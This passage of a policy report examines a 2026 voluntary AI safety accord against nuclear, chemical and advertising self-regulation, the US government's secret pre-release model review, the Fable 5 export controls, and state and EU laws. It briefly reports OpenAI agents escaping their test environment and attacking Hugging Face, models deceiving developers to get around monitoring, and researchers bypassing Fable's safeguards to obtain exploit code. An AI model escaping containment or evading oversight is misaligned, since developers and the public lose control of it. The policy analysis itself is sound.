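A simpler check gave similar results. In 2024, for the commitments' first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. Both checks depend on what companies chose to say about themselves, so the similar results are only moderately reassuring.

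Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and require some public proof, such as a report after six months on what each company has done. For the accord, such a report would be due on 29 March 2027, but none of the signatories has promised one.

### The Seoul thresholds

The companies made a more demanding promise in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Nvidia joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. All six signatories of the accord had already promised to stop in some circumstances,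 a promise the accord doesn't include.

The deadline worked fairly well. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks within about a week of the summit. By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, out of twenty that had signed by then. xAI issued a draft as the summit opened and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it. This is a mildly encouraging precedent for the 31 December deadline by which, Stan reported, the six companies must have auditors and safety teams.

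The twelve frameworks scored poorly when Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed them in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, but the researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% just by copying its peers' best practices, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

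Some companies then failed to follow through or changed their minds. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published nothing on its safety tests for about three weeks. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which it denied. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it wasn't a frontier model. A signatory could give the same answer under the accord, which doesn't define "frontier model".

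Anthropic's case is the most troubling, because it had probably taken such promises more seriously than anyone. In February 2026 it dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment not to train a more powerful model until it had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping while less careful rivals carried on wouldn't make the world safer. That may well be true, but any company could use the same argument to excuse breaking a promise that became hard to keep. This is a strong reason to want rules that apply to all companies.

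### Paris and Dumfries House

Two more sets of promises have followed the accord. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the first, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. On either list, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that also signed the accord. The United States did not sign the declaration, although Bessent, a member of the Super Intelligence Force, took part in the discussions.

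The Paris text is stronger than the accord in several places. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". That wording would have covered the experiments from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to accept oversight by national authorities.

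The Paris declaration is weaker than the accord on outside checks. Its developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", while the accord's companies promised an external auditor without any such condition. On incidents, the declaration's signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak, and it sets no shared limit on risk. The accord is also stronger in its promise of a board committee, but the declaration is stronger on an off switch and on publishing findings.

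The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are much more general. They came out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles held in Scotland in September. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarises them. Under the principles, AI should benefit both people and nature, developers of the most advanced systems should be careful as a matter of common sense, and AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design".

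It isn't clear that any company formally signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google among the signatories. Constantin reports only that people from those companies worked on the text. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) calls the principles a framework that grew out of confidential discussions. Whether companies signed matters less than it would for the accord, since nobody could prove that a company had failed to serve humanity. The foundation, which drafted the text, says it never meant to create a system of regulation, so it would be unfair to judge the principles as a failed attempt at one.

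### Bode's two examples

These AI promises are too recent to show how self-regulation works out over decades. Other industries have a longer record, and Bode appeals to it when he says corporate America loves "toothless" regimes of this kind. He names Facebook's Oversight Board and the advertising industry's National Advertising Division, which are quite different, but gives no evidence of how either has performed.

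Facebook opened the Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about posts it had removed or left up. The company, now Meta, put $130 million into a trust for the board so that it wouldn't immediately lose its funding after an unwelcome ruling. Meta has promised to obey rulings on individual posts. It has to respond to the board's broader recommendations but can reject them.

In 2021 Facebook's Oversight Board received more than a million appeals, decided 20 cases and overruled the company in 14. The board was evidently willing to act independently, but its main weakness was its reliance on Facebook for information. That autumn The Wall Street Journal revealed that a programme called cross-check had shielded millions of prominent users from the normal rules. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, and the board complained that the company had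 not been "fully forthcoming". In January 2025 Zuckerberg loosened Meta's rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

Bode is right that the Oversight Board has little control over the decisions that matter most to Meta. His case is weaker if he means that the board prevented regulation, since the European Union adopted a strict law on online platforms in 2022, when the board was already fully operating. Zuckerberg, who created the board, also drafted the accord. The accord is worse in one respect, because the board publishes its rulings, so the public can at least see when Meta ignores its advice.

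The National Advertising Division has a better record. Advertising trade groups founded it in 1971, when they feared tougher government rules, so Bode's account of the motive is fair. Most of its cases begin when a company complains about a competitor's advertisement. The division's lawyers ask the advertiser for its evidence, decide whether it supports the claim and publish the result. The advertiser can appeal to a review panel. If the advertiser refuses to take part or comply, the division can refer the case to the FTC.

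The division says that more than 90% of advertisers comply, though that is its own figure, and an advertiser may find it easy to withdraw a campaign that has nearly finished anyway. Still, the regime gets companies to change their advertisements at a rival's request, usually within months and without a lawsuit, so it is more than the "artifice" Bode calls it. It works because the claims are specific, competitors have a reason to complain, and a regulator can take over. It is also fragile. In 2025 AT&T sued the organisation that runs the division after the organisation objected to AT&T using the division's findings in advertisements attacking T-Mobile.

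The division could even be somewhat useful for the accord. If a signatory advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls, a rival could challenge that claim before the division far more cheaply than in court, and the signatory would have to produce its evidence.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow six codes covering areas such as pollution prevention, plant safety and emergency planning. For more than a decade, they didn't have to let outsiders check whether they kept these promises, and the association had no working system of penalties. At that stage the programme resembled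 the accord, though its codes were far more detailed and, unlike the accord, it had no outside auditors.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, in 2000. They compared members' and non-members' plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that federal law requires factories to report. Members' plants improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for their reputation and leave the work to others.

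One objection is that dirtier companies were more likely to join, so the members may have had a harder task. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The exact figure depends on their statistical assumptions, but two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

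The same two economists, however, found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%, in data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2005. The programme apparently failed at one aim but succeeded at another, with the same members and weak enforcement.

The most likely explanation is that accidents are expensive and easy to notice. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant, makes the news and alarms the neighbours of every other chemical works, while slightly higher emissions do none of these things. If that is right, the signatories will probably try hardest to prevent incidents that outsiders will notice, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers. They may be much less careful about a monitor that covers only half their experiments, even though such incidents begin with gaps like that.

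Researchers could discover this only because Congress had required factories to report their emissions since the 1980s, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Nobody could do the same study of the accord, because the companies' incident reports and audits are not public and the developers that stayed out, such as Microsoft and Amazon, publish no comparable figures.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

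The American nuclear industry did better. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by December the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant in the country belongs to it.

About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other operators. The team watches the staff at work for roughly two weeks, then grades the plant from 1 to 5. According to Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the institute shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the heads of the worst plants have to face their peers. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account, so a bad one can cost money.

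This pressure was not always enough. For years the institute privately warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. The institute then told the company bluntly that its senior management was at fault, and within months the president had resigned and the chairman had retired early. The company heeded the institute only once the plant was losing money every day.

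The industry's safety record improved greatly. In 2010 the institute's head, James Ellis, testified that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period and many plants changed hands. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that some measures of safety improved after electricity companies sold their reactors to new owners. The institute and the regulator also both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid. Even so, most scholars treat the institute as one of the clearest successes of self-regulation.

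The institute achieved this in near-total secrecy, which complicates a common criticism of the accord. It doesn't publish its grades or reports, partly because staff talk more freely when they don't expect to be quoted in the press. An audit can evidently work without publication if somebody outside the company reads it and can act on it. For a nuclear plant, those readers are the institute, the other chief executives and the insurer, followed closely by the regulator. Under the accord, the only guaranteed readers are the company's own directors.

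### How the accord compares

A credible regulator backed each of the two more successful bodies. The FTC can pursue a stubborn advertiser, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found the same pattern more widely in a 2010 study of American factories covered by the Clean Air Act. Factories that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Those with a poor record were less likely to do so.

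The accord is weak here, because neither the government's task force nor the FTC has a general power to stop a dangerous training run. The threat of a new law may be growing. LaCasse notes that Democrats will lead the next Congress and that companies are already pitching their own proposals. But Trump opposes a law, and the signatories know he can veto one.

The accord also has no peer inspection. This may be its greatest missed opportunity, because the people best able to find a flaw in OpenAI's sandbox probably work for Anthropic or Google. Competition is the obstacle, since an engineer from Google who read OpenAI's training logs could learn a great deal that would help Google take OpenAI's customers. Electricity companies mostly avoided this problem in 1979 because most had a monopoly in their own region. An engineer from Ohio could inspect a reactor in Pennsylvania without learning anything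 his employer could use to take its customers.

The oil industry faced this problem after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. The presidential commission on the disaster recommended a safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's, while recognising that oil companies guard their technology from one another. The commission wanted the institute to be independent of the oil industry's lobbying group, but the group set up a centre for offshore safety inside its own organisation.

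AI companies could avoid some of the difficulty by lending engineers to a neutral institute for a few years at a time, under strict rules on what they may take back to their employers. Six large developers already have a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members averaged 74% in Wang and colleagues' study, compared with 41% for the other companies, though the gap may only reflect that bigger and more safety-minded companies joined. Neither xAI nor Nvidia was a member at the time, and the forum doesn't inspect any companies.

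The accord has no penalties, and experience elsewhere suggests that this will affect which companies join as well as how they behave. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes and found that Responsible Care had attracted the more polluting companies in its industry, while a forestry programme that had expelled members for non-compliance had not. The accord's six companies include some with fairly good records, so this hasn't been a serious problem so far. But a developer with a poor record could adopt the same four safeguards and claim to meet the accord's standard, and no inspection would show otherwise. Insurance could supply a penalty without a law, as it does for reactors, if AI developers bought enough cover for damage to outsiders and their insurers insisted on reading the audits.

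The last condition, the one in Rees's title, is that an accident at one company can hurt the others. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants, so each had a selfish reason to care how the others ran theirs. The AI companies share some of this exposure. OpenAI was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack added to the public alarm that brought all six companies to the White House. Voters who object to data centers also care little which company owns them.

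But an AI company can gain from a rival's accident. A household near Three Mile Island couldn't buy its electricity from a safer reactor, whereas a business that no longer trusts OpenAI's agents can switch to Anthropic's or Google's fairly quickly. When incidents are on the scale of those in 2026, each company therefore probably has more reason to make itself look safer than to help its rivals become safe. A much worse accident might lead to strict regulation of the whole industry, and the signatories would then be hostages of each other in Rees's sense. The nuclear companies founded their institute only after such an accident.

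## The government's own review of models before release

When the six companies signed the accord, the federal government already had a separate system for testing frontier models before their public release. Officials finished designing it in August 2026 and declined to publish it. In June, before the system was ready, the administration forced one developer to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to limit a launch, neither of which anyone could do under the accord.

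### Executive Order 14409

The review system began with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that alarmed officials because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models and had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, and the system as written largely matches what they wanted.

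Trump signed the order on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about cybersecurity. It directs agencies to protect their own networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury where the government and companies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

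The third section creates the review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence) and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) had 60 days, until 1 August, to design it. They had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

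The same three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. Under the order, the 30 days are those before the partners are due to receive the model, although press reports usually describe them as the 30 days before release. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, it would reach the public about six weeks after officials first saw it.

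The review's threshold depends only on hacking, whereas the accord also names biology and chemistry. A model that was dangerous only in those two fields wouldn't count as covered under the order.

### The unpublished framework

Officials have confirmed very little about the framework. On 3 August, one told Axios that it had been ready by the deadline and that the administration wouldn't "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* includes a similar confirmation, also without details.

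The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Those present agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that only selected companies would know the details and that they could choose whether to take part.

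The remaining details come from people who spoke anonymously, mostly to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several offices take part, so no single agency is in charge.

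The same sources said officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This is sensible because the last stages of training can change what a model can do, but it leaves little time to fix any problems the testers find.

If these accounts are right, a review probably starts when a developer a couple of months from launch asks whether its new model is covered. The NSA's director would then compare the model's results on the classified test with the threshold. If the model is over the threshold, the developer would give it to officials to test for up to a month, and the two sides would agree on the trusted partners. The partners would then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before the public, including criminals, gets access.

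The order and the leaks don't cover what happens if the officials object. The order gives them no power to hold a model back, so the developer could refuse if they asked for better safeguards or a delay. The officials would then have to use another law, as the Commerce Department did in June.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt for now (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Officials told companies they were considering including open models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Huang, who favours open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August meeting, though there's no evidence that he affected the text.

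The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so checking before release matters more for open models. The best defence of the exemption is that open models usually trail the leading closed ones, and that many of the strongest come from Chinese companies that would ignore an American review. That defence weakens as open models improve.

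#### The case for secrecy

The NSA has good reason to keep the test itself secret. If it published its hacking tasks, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn what the agency considers dangerous.

But that reason doesn't apply to the whole framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), by a governance consultant, points out that export rules have long stated publicly how strong an encryption product must be before controls apply, while officials kept their methods of assessing it classified. The government could similarly publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review and keep the test questions secret.

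Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that the administration had largely left developers of open models out of the preview. A small company that hopes to build a frontier model can't plan for a review it knows only from leaks. The framework was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also still secret in mid-October, two weeks after the companies signed the accord.

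### Anthropic's withdrawn models

The clearest use of government power came ten days after Trump signed the order, when the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. On 9 June Anthropic had released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

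Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on exporting civilian technology that could serve intelligence purposes but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of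 this kind.

Anthropic explained the reason more fully on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

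Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Officials may have had classified reasons to worry, but they haven't published evidence against Anthropic's account. One official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic might have refused an informal request that afternoon because it thought the finding trivial.

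Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a congresswoman asked him about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he wouldn't confirm or deny the report. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks and denied that it was "based on a phone call". He acknowledged that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter, but said the law didn't require them to.

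The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding work more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls, in which he referred to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Atlantic Council notes that he also said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Customers got Fable back on 1 July, nineteen days after losing it.

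The government gained better access to Anthropic's work and got one weakness fixed. But to do so, it shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users over a weakness that, if Anthropic's tests were sound, didn't make the product unusually dangerous. De Mooy observes that universities, banks and health systems learned without warning that officials could shut off a supplier they depended on. The government had already helped test Fable before its release, so such a review evidently doesn't protect a developer from a recall three days later.

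### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release to a few approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities, according to a source quoted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).

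In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. The preview began on 26 June. By 8 July the administration had cleared a general release, which OpenAI set for the next day, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The government again cited cybersecurity as its concern, and it did not order OpenAI to do anything.

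GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began two days after the planned release date. Officials had spent about two weeks controlling which customers could use the model, but the attack came from a test inside OpenAI. Blaming the officials would be unfair, since OpenAI itself was slow to realise what its agents had done. But a review that focuses on the launch will miss dangers that arise while the developer is still training or testing the model. The accord's promises of continuous monitoring and in-house checks cover at least part of that period.

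### The argument that this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He explains his reasoning at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where he is a vice president. He bases his argument on three events taken together. The government showed with Anthropic that it could take a model away from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a request to limit its own launch and waited for officials to clear a wider one. The administration then completed a secret framework for future launches. Conner grants that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that a company that has watched all three can't treat the next request as optional.

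It is hard to call the review process voluntary, and Kessler's testimony is the best evidence of that. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

People with quite different politics agree on this. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argues that the order had really created an involuntary preapproval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed it. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

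The administration still calls the framework voluntary, and the order supports that description. One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication, argues that Trump couldn't have created such a requirement by order without a statute authorising it, and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried.

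Conner calls the June controls "a stark contradiction" of that clause. This is slightly too strong, because the clause only limits what one section of the order authorises, and Lutnick used a different law. But this should give developers little reassurance, because the Commerce Department can still require a licence under its own powers despite the order's promise of no licensing.

Those powers have limits. Export controls apply to foreigners, and Anthropic lost its domestic market only because it couldn't tell which of its customers were American. A developer that reliably checked identities from the start could keep serving Americans, so it would be harder to shut down. We also don't know whether a court would have upheld Lutnick's order, because Anthropic complied with it and negotiated. The government's control over releases therefore depends partly on companies choosing not to contest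 its orders.

Conner is mostly right about the leading developers' closed models. If anything, the word "licensing" makes the arrangement sound fairer than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, expect a decision with reasons and appeal against a refusal. Nobody outside the process has seen evidence that a developer can do any of these things here.

#### Questions without public answers

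Conner asks, among other things, which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could affect safety directly, because Britain's institute was among Fable's testers. If a developer had to wait for American approval before showing a model to British experts, it might release the model after fewer people had checked it for flaws. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

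De Mooy asks what happens when the 30 days end. She wants the company to be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific law and state their reasons, so a review could not continue indefinitely. She also asks how a developer can challenge a decision and what the public will learn. She accepts that a government can reasonably check models with advanced hacking abilities before release, as governments have done for decades with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

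According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access as trusted partners in August, and the government hadn't published how it chose them. A bank that gets a strong hacking model a month early can repair its software before criminals get the same model, an advantage that banks off the list don't have. Conner imagines the Republican National Committee getting a new model before an election while its Democratic counterpart has to wait. He gives no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public couldn't easily find out if it did.

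Conner also worries that Trump could hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through. The government's dealings with Anthropic give some support to this concern. According to the Atlantic Council, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, which led to litigation, while the Commerce Department kept an agreement to test its models. Still, Conner concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

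The June episode may also make companies less candid. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with government testers if it can trigger restrictions. They could also withhold the reports of rogue behaviour that the Super Intelligence Force has requested since October, because a report may give officials a reason to suspend their product. The council proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before issuing an emergency order and notify Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Officials could still have stopped Fable under those rules, but they would have had to put their reasons in writing.

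### The comparison with Biden's programme

The technology policy blog Techdirt criticised the plan four weeks before Trump signed the order. In *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), Mike Masnick recalls that under President Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give early access to their models to the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's specialists ran standard tests, published some results and could not block a release. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz attacked Biden's approach to AI as ruinous and backed Trump partly because of it. Trump revoked Biden's policy on his first day back in office. Masnick argues that Trump was now rebuilding it in a "much sloppier, worse version", with intelligence agencies replacing the standards experts and possibly a power to reject models.

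Masnick was right about the agencies, since the order puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models it covers and reduces NIST to a body that others consult. He also expected less openness, and De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to Biden's institute, to stop publishing its assessments of models. Masnick also feared a power to reject models. The order's text contains no such power, but Lutnick found one elsewhere within ten days.

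The Biden-era testing survived under another name, so it's less accurate to say that Trump abolished the old programme and then recreated it. Anthropic describes nearly two years of continuous work with the government on testing models before release. CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The order placed a secret system above this testing.

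The move to the NSA has some merit. The agency employs some of the world's best hackers and knows which weaknesses foreign governments are exploiting, so it can probably judge a model's offensive abilities better than a standards body can. But it is poorly suited to explaining its judgements in public. The Atlantic Council's proposal seems better. Under it, CAISI would lead the evaluations under public agreements, CISA would supply information about threats, and the export bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. CAISI would first need more money and a confirmed director.

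### Whether the review is a guardrail

When Trump dismissed calls for guardrails in September, his own officials were already reviewing AI models before release. That review fits the word "guardrails" better than the accord does. Tucker used the word for the review in the headline of *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026), more than seven weeks before the lunch at the White House.

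The United States has guardrails on at least the release of the most capable closed AI models. In June the government restricted the newest models of two leading developers within two weeks, and both complied. An auditor or board committee under the accord might do the same, but only if the company had given it the power. Critics who judge American oversight by the accord alone therefore underestimate what the government can do.

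The review can't do much for public trust. It covers hacking but not jobs, children or most of the other things voters were worried about. It exempts open models and, as far as anyone outside knows, doesn't cover what developers do with a model during training. Its strictest measure so far may also have fallen on a model that posed no more of the danger officials were worried about than its rivals did.

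As an easy improvement, De Mooy suggests that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures wouldn't help hackers. Without them, a hospital that buys access to a new model can't find out whether officials tested it unless the developer discloses it.

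## Binding laws and bills that cover the same ground

Three American states and the European Union had already codified some of the accord's steps when its closing lines suggested that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first of the state laws on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House lunch.

### California, New York and Illinois

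California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, are all far above that revenue threshold. So is Nvidia, but the law covers it only if one of its own models crosses the computing threshold.

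A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and decides whether to use a model internally. The company chooses the contents, much as it chooses its own controls under the accord, but the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow them. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outsiders took part in them.

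The law's main weakness is its narrow definition of harm. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury.

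OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face to California, because nobody was hurt. A developer may also have to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to produce it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, cites recent assessments that state laws may be ill-equipped for events like July's.

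SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with these risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so and must normally tell company directors about such reports every quarter. The accord has no similar provisions. If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives in the spring about monitoring held jobs of that kind, California law may already have given them some protection and a route to the board.

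New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it has the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish a framework, but they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones. The state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers.

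Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *A View from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, identifies these audits as the main difference from the laws in California and New York.

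### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against hackers and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

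The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power that SB 53 does not give Californian officials.

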